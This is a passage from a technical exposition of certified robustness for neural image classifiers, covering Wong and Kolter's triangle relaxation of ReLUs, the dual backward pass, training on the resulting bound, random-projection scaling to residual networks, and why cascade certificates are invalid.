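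Suppose for now that the pre-activation bounds ℓ and u of every hidden unit are known. For an unstable unit, the possible pairs (a, z) lie on the bent line z = max(a, 0) between a = ℓ and a = u. Wong and Kolter allow every pair in a triangle around that line:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(a − ℓ).

The triangle's corners are (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The first two inequalities give its lower edges, and the last gives the upper edge, which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains this graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can be tighter. The relaxation is loosest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). Stable units keep their exact equation, z = a or z = 0.

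Wong and Kolter note that Ehlers had already used the triangle relaxation in 2017, as one step in an exact verifier's larger combinatorial search.

With the triangles in place, the worst margin over one rival has a lower bound given by the following problem, where c is 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere:

- minimise c·a_k
- subject to a_(i+1) = W_i z_i + b_i for every layer,
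- each coordinate of z₁ within ε of the same coordinate of x,
- the exact equation for each stable unit and the three triangle inequalities for each unstable one.

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program that standard software can solve. But the program has a variable for every activation in the network, and training would require solving it for each image and each rival class at every step, which Wong and Kolter consider intractable.

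### The dual as a backward pass

As with the semidefinite program, duality removes the need for a solver. Attach a vector of multipliers ν_(i+1) to each layer's linear equation and add the result to the objective:

c·a_k + Σ_i ν_(i+1)·(a_(i+1) − W_i z_i − b_i).

At any point that satisfies the equations, the added terms are zero and the expression equals the margin. If we drop the equations and keep the other constraints, the minimum of the expression cannot rise, so it is a lower bound on the margin for every choice of ν.

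The minimisation is easy because the equations were the only thing connecting the layers. Write ν̂_i = W_iᵀν_(i+1) and collect the terms by variable:

(c + ν_k)·a_k − Σ_i ν_(i+1)·b_i − ν̂₁·z₁ + Σ_units (νa − ν̂z).

The scores a_k are now unconstrained, so the minimum is −∞ unless ν_k = −c. The input z₁ can move freely within its ball, and the dual-norm formula for linear functions gives −x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁. That leaves one small problem for each hidden unit, which is to minimise νa − ν̂z over its triangle. A linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner, so the answer is the smallest of

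ℓν, 0 and u(ν − ν̂).

Suppose first that ν̂ is positive, so a larger output from this unit would reduce the margin. Raising ν lowers ℓν and raises u(ν − ν̂), so the best choice for this unit makes the two equal, at ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ). The unit then contributes ℓν, which is negative.

If ν̂ is negative, a larger output would increase the margin. Setting ν = αν̂ for any α between 0 and 1 makes both ℓν and u(ν − ν̂) non-negative, so the minimum is 0 and the unit contributes nothing to the bound. A stable unit also contributes nothing, with ν = ν̂ if it is always on and ν = 0 if it is always off.

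These rules define a procedure that starts from −c at the output and works towards the input. At each layer it multiplies by W_iᵀ to get ν̂_i, and then multiplies each entry by a slope to get ν_i:

| Unit | Slope applied to ν̂ |
|---|---|
| always off | 0 |
| always on | 1 |
| unstable, ν̂ positive | u/(u − ℓ) |
| unstable, ν̂ negative | α, anywhere in [0, 1] |

The dual network works almost like backpropagation, which multiplies the signal by the transposed weights and, at each ReLU, passes it if the unit is on at the current input and blocks it otherwise. The dual network differs only at units that could be either on or off within the ball, where it passes part of the signal.

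Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, later rebuilt the derivation from separate pieces, one for each operation in the network. This version shows that the ReLUs, not the linear layers, introduce all of the looseness in the bound.

### The four terms of the bound

The sum of the pieces is the objective that Wong and Kolter call J:

J = −Σ_i ν_(i+1)·b_i − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ_unstable ℓ·max(ν, 0).

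Replacing each ReLU with multiplication by its slope gives a simplified network. The bias term and the input term add up to this network's margin at the clean input. Since the pass starts from −c, the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels is −ν̂₁.

The next term, ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, is the same as for a linear classifier with gradient ν̂₁. For other norm balls, the dual of the ball's norm again replaces the ℓ₁ norm.

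The last term comes from the unstable units. Since ℓ is negative, the term lowers the bound, but only for units whose output reduces the margin. For each of these, the relaxation lets the attacker choose an output on the upper edge of the triangle, which does not pass through the origin. The term subtracts the height of that edge at a = 0, weighted by the unit's influence on the margin.

If no unit is unstable, the last term disappears, every slope is 0 or 1, and J is the exact worst margin.

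### The free slope

The parameter α is the slope of a line z = αa through the origin. For α between 0 and 1, this line lies on or below the ReLU everywhere, so it is a valid lower limit on the unit's output. A poor choice of α in this range weakens the bound but never produces a false certificate. The value of α can differ between unstable units and, for each unit, between rival classes.

Wong and Kolter proved in their first theorem that maximising J over all the slopes is the dual of the linear program. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, such programs and their duals have the same optimal value, so moving to the dual does not by itself loosen the bound. They also examined whether taking the dual of the original non-convex problem, without the triangles, would give a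 tighter bound. For ReLU networks, the best bound from that dual is the same as the best bound from the triangles.

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the upper edge, instead of searching for the best slopes. An unstable unit then multiplies ν̂ by the same number whether ν̂ is positive or negative, so the entire backward pass is linear. This choice replaces the triangle with a larger region, the strip between two parallel lines, but it allows a single set of matrix products to be used for every rival class and, as described below, every hidden unit.

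### The worked example

The network with two hidden units has margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1. At the input (0.5, 0.25) with ε = 0.5, the pre-activation bounds are [−0.25, 1.75] and [−0.75, 1.25], and the exact worst-case margin is 0.5.

The backward pass starts from −1. Multiplying by the output weights, 1 and −1, gives ν̂ = −1 for the first unit and +1 for the second. The first unit's output helps the margin, so its slope α is free. The second unit's output hurts it, so its slope is 1.25/(1.25 + 0.75) = 0.625. Hence ν = (−α, 0.625). One more multiplication, by the first-layer weights, gives

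ν̂₁ = (0.625 − α, −0.625 − α).

The bias term contributes 1, and the penalty for the unstable second unit is −0.75 × 0.625 ≈ −0.469. The other two terms depend on α:

| α | Bias | Input term | −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ | Unstable-unit penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.156 | −0.625 | −0.469 | −0.25 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.625 | −0.469 | 0.219 |
| 0.875 (fixed choice) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.875 | −0.469 | 0.156 |
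| 1 | 1 | 0.594 | −1 | −0.469 | 0.125 |

Wong and Kolter's slope, 1.75/2 = 0.875, certifies the input with a margin of 0.156, and the best slope gives 0.219. With α = 0 the certificate fails, although the input is safe, because the bound counts the first unit's output as 0 while the second unit is at its maximum of 1.25. The only input in the ball that brings the second unit to 1.25 is (1, −0.25), where the first unit outputs 0.75.

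Solving the linear program directly also gives 0.219, at the point (0.25, −0.25). The second unit's input there is 0.5, so its real output is also 0.5, but the triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.781. The difference of 0.281 is the whole gap between 0.219 and the true worst margin of 0.5.

At this radius, the gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues gives a better value, 0.293. At smaller radii the linear bound can be better, because it improves as units become stable, while the gradient bound always subtracts 2.414ε.

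| ε | Unstable units | Exact worst margin | Linear bound, fixed slope | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.198 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.293 |

Doubling the radius from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly triples the linear bound's shortfall, from 0.125 to 0.344. The wider ball makes the first unit unstable and enlarges the second unit's triangle.

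### Computing ℓ and u layer by layer

The derivation so far has taken the pre-activation bounds as given. For the first hidden layer, the dual-norm formula gives them exactly. For later layers, Wong and Kolter use J. The derivation works for any linear function of the final layer, so one can cut the network off at a hidden layer and treat the input to a single unit as the output. If c selects that unit, J is a valid lower bound ℓ, and replacing c with −c makes J the negative of a valid upper bound u.

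The algorithm therefore moves forward one layer at a time. Once it has the bounds ℓ and u for every unit in a layer, it classifies each unit as always on, always off or unstable and fixes its slope. It bounds the margins over the rival classes last.

For a unit in a new layer, let ψ be its pre-activation at the clean input in the simplified network, g the gradient of that value with respect to the pixels, and w_j the weight it gives to the pre-activation of each earlier unstable unit j. Then

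ℓ = ψ − ε‖g‖₁ + Σ_j ℓ_j·max(−w_j, 0),

u = ψ + ε‖g‖₁ − Σ_j ℓ_j·max(w_j, 0).

Every ℓ_j is negative, so each earlier unstable unit widens the range on one side. In the example, treating the margin as a pre-activation gives the range [0.156, 2.594], while the true range is [0.5, 2.5]. If the network had another layer, that layer would use the wider range, so its triangles would be larger.

The fixed slope saves a lot of computation. Because the pass is linear, replacing c with −c only flips signs, so the same matrices give both ℓ and u. At each new layer, the algorithm multiplies its existing matrices by that layer's slopes and weights instead of starting again from the input. If the slopes depended on the sign of ν̂, each target unit would need its own pass.

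The algorithm still requires a lot of computation. Computing ψ takes only one ordinary pass through the simplified network, but the ℓ1 norm and the max terms are not linear, so the algorithm needs each entry of g and each w_j separately. This requires a pass for every input coordinate, of which an MNIST image has 784, and another for every unstable unit, starting from that unit's layer. Wong and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the total grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

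Wong and Kolter call this the part of their method that scales worst. Their MNIST network has only 4,804 hidden units, but training it took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They considered direct computation infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset.

### How loose the bound gets

Wong and Kolter first looked at networks with random weights. Each network had two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, so the researchers could sample the input square densely and draw the true set of reachable outputs beside its convex enclosure. The two nearly coincided at ε = 0.05, but at 0.1 and 0.25 the enclosure became much larger than the true set, as more units turned unstable and each triangle grew.

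For one of the networks at ε = 0.05, they also computed a naive layerwise bound, which gives each unit a range of values and lets the units in a layer vary independently within their ranges.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [1.81, 1.85] | [−1.33, −1.29] |
| Naive layerwise bound | [−11.68, 13.47] | [−16.36, 11.48] |

The naive range for the first output is about 600 times as wide as the true one. When two units respond to the same pixel and their effects on the output cancel, the linear bound accounts for the cancellation, but the naive bound loses it at every layer, even for units that are always on and therefore linear.

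Wong and Kolter acknowledge that results on random networks are weak evidence about trained ones. Salman and colleagues ran a much larger test on trained networks, using over 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They solved the linear program exactly for the margins and the bounds of every hidden unit, then compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's shortcut and an exact integer-programming verifier. The figures below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact verifier was limited to an hour per image, so it gives only a range for the worst-case error of networks that are hard to verify.

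| Training | ε | Worst-case error | Certified error, linear program solved exactly | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

For the networks trained in other ways, solving the linear program exactly lowers certified error by about ten percentage points but still leaves a large gap. Better slopes can't close that gap, because the triangle relaxation itself is too loose.

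For the networks trained on the bound, by contrast, the certified error at ε = 0.1 is less than four percentage points above the true error, and the triangles account for nearly three quarters of the excess. At ε = 0.3 the excess is seven points, and almost all of it comes from the fixed slopes and the wider pre-activation bounds they produce. However, the ε = 0.3 network misclassifies 39% of clean images, so a tighter certificate would have little practical value.

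Salman and colleagues give several reasons why the relaxation is loose. It relaxes each unit over its own range and ignores which combinations of values within a layer can occur together. Errors in early bounds carry over into later ones, which matters most in very deep networks. Each unstable unit also makes the relaxation looser.

### Why training tightens the bound

The formula for J may explain why a network trained on the bound is much easier to certify. An unstable unit whose output hurts the margin lowers J by −uℓ/(u − ℓ) times its influence ν̂. This amount falls to zero as ℓ or u approaches zero and the unit becomes stable. Gradient descent can lower the loss by moving the unit's range to one side of zero or by reducing the unit's influence. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ favours weights that carry less of a pixel change through the network, and smaller weights also narrow the ranges.

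After training their MNIST network, Wong and Kolter counted the units of each type over the training images. Only a small share was unstable in any layer. In the first layer, more than half were always off for a typical image. In the third, about 90% were always off and hardly any were unstable. Having few unstable units also reduces the computation needed for the bound, since each one needs its own pass.

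They then solved the linear program for this network and compared its value with J. The two values were very close, much closer than for a network with random weights or one trained normally. This shows that the fixed slopes loosen the bound only slightly, but the comparison can't be used to find errors in the triangles, because those affect both values equally.

Wong and Kolter also compared the bound with an actual attack, the fast gradient sign method. They used a dataset of smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity, and trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units at several radii.

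| ε | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2% | 22.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.7% | 36.6% | 37.1% |
| 0.25 | 47.7% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns, so the bound is at most 0.6 points too high on these networks, even at radii where a random network's bound would be very loose. The training that makes the bound this tight also raises the clean error. At ε = 1 all three figures are identical, as one would expect from a network whose output no longer depends on its input.

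In the MNIST network trained on the bound, many of the convolutional filters are sparse, and some are entirely zero. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ term, which acts as a regulariser whose strength grows with ε. They say that much of the resulting networks' capacity often goes unused.

### Linear bounds passed backwards

The same bound can be derived without duality. We bound each ReLU above and below by a straight line and write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. We then replace each unit's output with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Repeating this step layer by layer leaves a linear function of the pixels, and the dual-norm formula gives its minimum over the ball. Salman and colleagues showed that this procedure reproduces Wong and Kolter's algorithm exactly. Program-verification researchers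 call the replacement step back-substitution, and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it for DeepPoly, one of the most widely used certifiers.

The methods differ mainly in the lower line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets α = 1 when u ≥ |ℓ| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly also chooses between 0 and 1 by area, according to *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020). On two large fully connected networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Wong and Kolter's parallel lines did, but took roughly twice the computing time.

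Area is only a rule of thumb because it ignores how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. In the two-unit example, CROWN's rule gives α = 1 and a margin of 0.125, slightly worse than the fixed slope's 0.156. The best α, 0.625, makes the first pixel's effects through the two units cancel, and finding it requires considering both units together.

Later verifiers therefore optimise the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, which is sound because every α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reports that bounds optimised in this way can be tighter than those from linear-programming solvers. This is consistent with the duality result because the solver keeps ℓ and u fixed, while optimising the slopes can also tighten the ℓ and u of later layers. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same approach, known as α-CROWN, on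 the grounds that the effects of poor slopes in early layers compound through the rest of the network.

For activation functions other than the ReLU, changing the slope of a bounding line can make the bound invalid. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, choose any slope m for the upper line and then shift the line up until it lies on or above the function f over the unit's range [ℓ, u]. Its intercept is then the maximum of f(a) − ma over that range. The shift makes the bound sound for every slope, so the optimiser can change m freely. In their experiments, which included smooth activations such as GELU, the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing verifiers.

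## Training on the linear bound and scaling it up

For each rival class j, the backward pass gives a lower bound J_j on the margin m_j over the whole ball. Wong and Kolter train by negating these bounds and using them in place of the network's scores in the ordinary loss function.

### A loss built from margin bounds

Let J be the vector with entry J_j for each rival class j and 0 for the correct class y. The theorem behind the training method is

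max over δ in the ball of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ L(−J, y).

The loss L must be translation invariant, meaning that adding the same constant to every score leaves L unchanged. It must also be monotonic, meaning that raising a rival class's score while the correct class's score stays fixed never lowers L.

The proof starts with any fixed δ in the ball. Subtracting the correct class's score, f_y(x + δ), from every score leaves the loss unchanged, by translation invariance. The correct class now has score 0, and each rival j has score −m_j(x + δ), which is at most −J_j because J_j is a lower bound on the margin. By monotonicity, raising each rival's score to −J_j cannot lower the loss, so L(−J, y) is at least the loss at δ. Since L(−J, y) does not depend on δ, it also bounds the loss for the worst δ.

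For cross-entropy, the right-hand side is the bound from the first section, with J_j in place of b_j. The implementation is short because it can reuse existing loss code. One backward pass handles all classes if it starts from a matrix with one column per class. The column for rival j has 1 for the correct class and −1 for j. The column for the correct class is all zeros, which gives the 0 in J.

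Classification error also has both properties, so the theorem applies to it as well as to the loss used in training. With classification error as the loss, the right-hand side is 0 when every J_j is positive, and its average over a test set is the certified error that papers report.

In the network with two hidden units, the fixed-slope bound at ε = 0.5 is 0.156, so the surrogate loss is log(1 + exp(−0.156)) ≈ 0.618. The true robust loss is 0.474. At ε = 0.25, the surrogate loss is 0.348 and the true robust loss is 0.313. At ε = 0.125, the two losses are equal because no unit is unstable.

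### The training loop and the growing radius

Wong and Kolter use no separate term for clean accuracy. The unaltered image belongs to the ball, so the surrogate loss also bounds the clean loss. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of images (50 on MNIST) and the current radius ε.
2. Go forward through the network, computing ℓ and u for each layer and fixing the slopes of its units.
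3. Compute J for each image and evaluate the cross-entropy at −J.
4. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights and update them with a standard optimiser.

The gradient in the last step also runs through the computation of ℓ and u, so an update can lower the loss by narrowing the range of a unit in an early layer.

Training usually starts with a small radius ε, which is then increased. When Wong and Kolter trained on MNIST at ε = 0.1 from the beginning, runs with some random initial weights never converged. Every such run they observed converged when they instead started at ε = 0.05 and raised it in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they raised ε from 0.001 to 0.01 over the same period.

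They report this as an observation, without a theory. A plausible reason is that the bound is very loose for random weights at a large radius. Early in training, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to shrink the weights until the output barely depends on the image, which leaves the network little to learn from. At a small radius, few units are unstable, and the surrogate is close to the true robust loss.

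The SVHN learning curves show the effect of the schedule. Wong and Kolter measured the training loss and error at the current ε, and both rose after the first few epochs until ε reached its final value. The certified error on test images, always measured at ε = 0.01, fell over the same period and then stopped improving. They concluded that the network was too small for the task.

Gradual increases became standard practice. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) built them into a small language for describing training objectives. A user can hold any setting at its starting value for some epochs, then move it linearly to its final value.

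### The first results

The table gives Wong and Kolter's 2018 results on four datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing images in the same format as MNIST, and HAR is the set of smartphone sensor readings described earlier.

| Dataset | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, trained on the bound | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
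| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The last three columns describe the network trained on the bound. PGD made the ordinarily trained networks misclassify 64% to 83% of the test inputs, and the bound certified none of these networks' inputs on any dataset except HAR.

For SVHN, the paper's text gives a certified error of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52%. These differ from the table's figures, probably because the text and the table describe different runs. In both, the gap between the two errors is about seven percentage points, much wider than on the other datasets.

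MNIST is the only one of the three image datasets where the network gained the guarantee with little loss of accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, clean error more than doubled, and a third of the images still had no certificate. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting and again suspected that the network lacked capacity. They also tried the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used. The linear bound gave these networks a lower certified error but a higher clean error than the semidefinite bound did, and Wong and Kolter suggested combining the two bounds.

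### Duals for skip connections and other layers

If capacity was the problem, the obvious next step was a larger, more modern network. But the original derivation covers only plain chains of linear layers and ReLUs. Many later image classifiers also have skip connections, which add one layer's output to a later layer's. Residual networks (ResNets) are built around these connections.

Wong and colleagues therefore derived the bound one operation at a time. Suppose the output z_i of layer i feeds one or more later layers j through functions f_ji. After attaching multipliers ν to the equations of the network, as before, and grouping the terms by layer, the amount that layer i takes away from the bound is

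max over z_i of [ Σ_j ν_j·f_ji(z_i) − ν_i·z_i ].

Replacing this maximum with anything larger keeps the bound valid. Each kind of operation then needs a rule for computing ν_i from the multipliers of later layers, and an amount to subtract. Wong and colleagues call this pair a dual layer.

| Operation | Rule for the multipliers | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer Wz + b | ν_i = Wᵀν_(i+1) | b·ν_(i+1) |
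| ReLU | multiply ν_(i+1) by the unit's slope: 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ) | −ℓ·max(ν_i, 0) for each unstable unit |
| Skip connection from layer i to layer j | add ν_j to ν_i | nothing |

The rules for linear layers and ReLUs come from Wong and Kolter's backward pass. A skip connection runs in the opposite direction in the dual network, as it does in backpropagation. A program can combine such rules to build the bound for a new architecture, much as automatic differentiation builds gradients.

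Other activation functions need their own relaxations. Hard tanh, for instance, leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips those outside that range. If ℓ is below −1 and u is above 1, Wong and colleagues enclose the function between a line through (ℓ, −1) and (1, 1) and a line through (−1, −1) and (u, 1). The lines are parallel only if u = −ℓ. The dual layer is then linear, as the faster method described below requires.

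Batch normalisation fits less well because it rescales each unit using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. Wong and colleagues treat the mean and variance as fixed numbers, which makes the operation a linear layer. They found that batch normalisation can help training converge but weakens the bound, because it centres the inputs to the ReLUs near zero, where the relaxation is loosest.

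### Estimating the bound with random projections

Wong and colleagues estimate the ℓ1 norm of the gradient from a few random combinations of its entries, which avoids a separate pass for every pixel and every unstable unit.

The method draws the random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean. If R₁, R₂, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then g₁R₁ + g₂R₂ + … has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by |g₁| + |g₂| + …, which is ‖g‖₁. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has median 1, so the median of |g·R| over many random vectors R is close to ‖g‖₁.

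In the two-unit example with the fixed slopes, the vector ν̂₁ is (−0.25, −1.5) and its ℓ1 norm is 1.75. If R₁ and R₂ are independent standard Cauchy variables, the sum −0.25R₁ − 1.5R₂ has the same distribution as 1.75 times a standard Cauchy variable, so the median absolute value of many such sums approaches 1.75.

This takes less computation because the backward pass is linear. Sending one random vector through the simplified network produces g·R for every unit of the next layer at once, without computing any g. Using r random vectors takes r passes, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

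The penalty for unstable units contains max(ν, 0), which equals half of ν + |ν|. As ℓ is negative,

Σ ℓ_j·max(ν_j, 0) = ½ ( Σ ℓ_j ν_j − Σ |ℓ_j ν_j| ),

with both sums over the unstable units. A single pass gives the first sum. The second is an ℓ1 norm, which the Cauchy method can estimate after multiplying each random number by ℓ_j for an unstable unit and by 0 for a stable one. (The formula that Wong and colleagues print for these multipliers seems to contain a misprint: it assigns 0 to the unstable units and u/(u − ℓ) to the others. The derivation in their appendix leads to the version here.)

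If an estimate falls below the true norm, J comes out too high. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the training loss is an upper bound, and a positive J doesn't prove robustness. This matters little during training, which only needs a useful gradient. At test time, Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound, which takes less memory than it would during training because there are no gradients to store.

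One proposed certificate for networks too large for the exact computation holds with high probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, whose errors have known limits, and inflates the estimate to be safe. All the estimates behind a certificate must hold at once, and the small MNIST network needs 6,572 of them. To keep the total risk of failure below 1%, the proposal's example takes the largest of ten estimates for each norm, each from 200 random vectors. That makes 2,000 vectors, while the exact norm over the pixels of an MNIST image needs only 784 passes, so the scheme could save computation only on much larger inputs.

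In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while random projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. With ten projections, one training epoch on the small MNIST network took less than a minute and under 700 MB of memory. Wong and Kolter's 100 epochs took five hours, or three minutes per epoch, on a different graphics processor, so for small networks the gain is more in memory than in time.

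### Larger networks

Wong and colleagues trained three architectures with 50 random projections. The small one is the network from Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiment, the large one has four convolutional layers, and the third is a residual network. These are the times per epoch:

| Network | Hidden units, MNIST | Seconds per epoch, MNIST | Hidden units, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per epoch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
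| Small | 4,804 | 74 | 6,244 | 48 |
| Large | 28,064 | 667 | 62,464 | 466 |
| Residual | 82,536 | 2,174 | 107,496 | 1,685 |

The residual networks have about 17 times as many hidden units as the small ones and take 29 to 35 times as long to train. Training time therefore grows somewhat faster than linearly, perhaps because the residual networks are also deeper, but much slower than quadratically, which would have meant a factor of nearly 300. A full run of 60 epochs with the residual network on MNIST would take about 36 hours.

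| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small, exact bound in training | 1.26% | 4.48% |
| | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| | Large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| | Residual | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
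| | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| | Residual | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The first two rows show that the random estimates raise certified error by about half a percentage point. The certified error in the first row is also lower than Wong and Kolter's 5.82% for the same architecture and bound. Wong and colleagues started ε at 0.01 instead of 0.05 and lowered the learning rate during training, which presumably accounts for most of the difference.

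The certified error of 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was a large improvement on the previous best reported figure of 80%. Newer methods have improved on all of these figures. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it is ironic for a paper about scaling to stop at CIFAR-10.

### How the ℓ1 term empties the network

Extra capacity helped much less at the larger radii, and the large network had a higher certified error than the small one on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, a regulariser that also left some of the MNIST network's filters at zero. For a network with one hidden layer, the term equals ε‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁, where D₁ holds the slopes of the hidden units.

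The robust loss of a two-class linear classifier contains the term ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of |w_i| has size 1 however small w_i is, so this term pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. Setting the derivatives with respect to w_i and b to zero shows that a pixel keeps any weight only if its average brightness differs between the two classes by more than 2ε, where the averages count each image in proportion to its influence on the gradient. An attacker can close any smaller gap by brightening the pixel by ε in one class and darkening it by ε in the other. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the gap must exceed 0.2 at ε = 0.1 and 0.6 at ε = 0.3.

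For the linear classifier the loss is exact, so training discards only pixels that really are unreliable. In a deep network the surrogate also penalises combinations of hidden values that no image in the ball can produce, so training may remove weights that no attacker could have exploited. This removal can be permanent. Once ε has stopped growing, a first-layer unit that is off throughout the ball around every training image has slope 0 in every backward pass, so no gradient reaches its weights and it stays off.

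At smaller radii, larger networks still did better, up to a point. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues doubled a network's width four times. The first three doublings reduced certified error from 6.51% to 4.79%, but the fourth raised it to 5.27%, which they attributed to overfitting. Adding convolutional layers reduced certified error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

Mirman and colleagues trained a much larger network, using bounds that take less computation and track a separate range for each unit. Their 99-layer DenseNet had about 967,000 hidden units, nine times as many as the residual network above. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified error was 78.1%, almost the same as the residual network's 78.2%, though its clean error was lower, at 63.6% against 71.3%. The larger network evidently did not certify many more images, but the two networks used different bounds, so the comparison does not isolate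 the effect of size. Mirman and colleagues' best certified error, 76.8%, came from the smallest network they tried.

### Cascades and their faulty certificate

Wong and colleagues tried to get around the wasted capacity by training a sequence of networks, called a cascade. They trained the first network on all the data, removed the training images it could certify, trained the second on the rest, and so on. To classify a new image, the cascade goes through the networks in order and returns the first label that comes with a certificate. They treated that certificate as applying to the whole cascade.

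On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this lowered the reported certified error of the residual network from 46.11% to 36.41%, while clean error rose from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST at 0.1, the best reported certified error fell to 3.13%.

These cascade figures are not valid, because a cascade can change its answer within the ball even when each member's certificate is sound. Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022). A certificate shows only that one network's label stays the same, and at a nearby input the cascade may take its answer from a different network.

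Suppose the input is a single number and ε = 1. The first network outputs A above −0.5 and B below, and the second always outputs B. At input 0, the first network outputs A but can't certify it, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. The cascade therefore uses the second network and returns B with a certificate. At input 0.8, the first network's boundary is 1.3 away, so it certifies A and the cascade returns A. The two inputs are less than ε apart, but the cascade returns different outputs for them.

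Mangal and colleagues then built an attack that exploits this weakness. It uses PGD to search for a nearby input where the networks before a chosen one fail to certify their predictions and the chosen one gives a wrong label. They ran it on the cascades released by Wong and colleagues, whose error rates differ somewhat from those in the 2018 paper.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean error, 2018 paper | Claimed certified error, 2018 paper | Claimed certified error, released cascade | Error under attack, released cascade |
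|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 3.13% | 3.13% | 3.93% | 82.49% |
| | Large | 3.18% | 3.42% | 3.73% | 86.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 33.64% | 33.64% | 34.59% | 92.33% |
| | Large | 35.24% | 41.62% | 34.50% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 39.35% | 39.35% | 43.35% | 49.87% |
| | Large | 36.08% | 38.84% | 35.13% | 41.85% |
| | Residual | 35.93% | 36.41% | not tested | not tested |
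| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 71.71% | 71.71% | 71.68% | 76.21% |
| | Large | 79.14% | 79.24% | 79.17% | 82.85% |
| | Residual | 70.77% | 70.95% | not tested | not tested |

The release contained only one network for each residual cascade, so there was no complete cascade to attack, but the proof also applies to these cascades.

On MNIST, the best single network in the small cascade at ε = 0.1 has a certified error of 5.06%, so no attack can push its error above that, but the cascade built around it fails on more than four fifths of the test images. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member. Their figures support this for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the cascade's error under attack was below the best member's certified error in every comparison. The CIFAR-10 cascades may therefore be an improvement, but nobody has a valid certificate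 for them.

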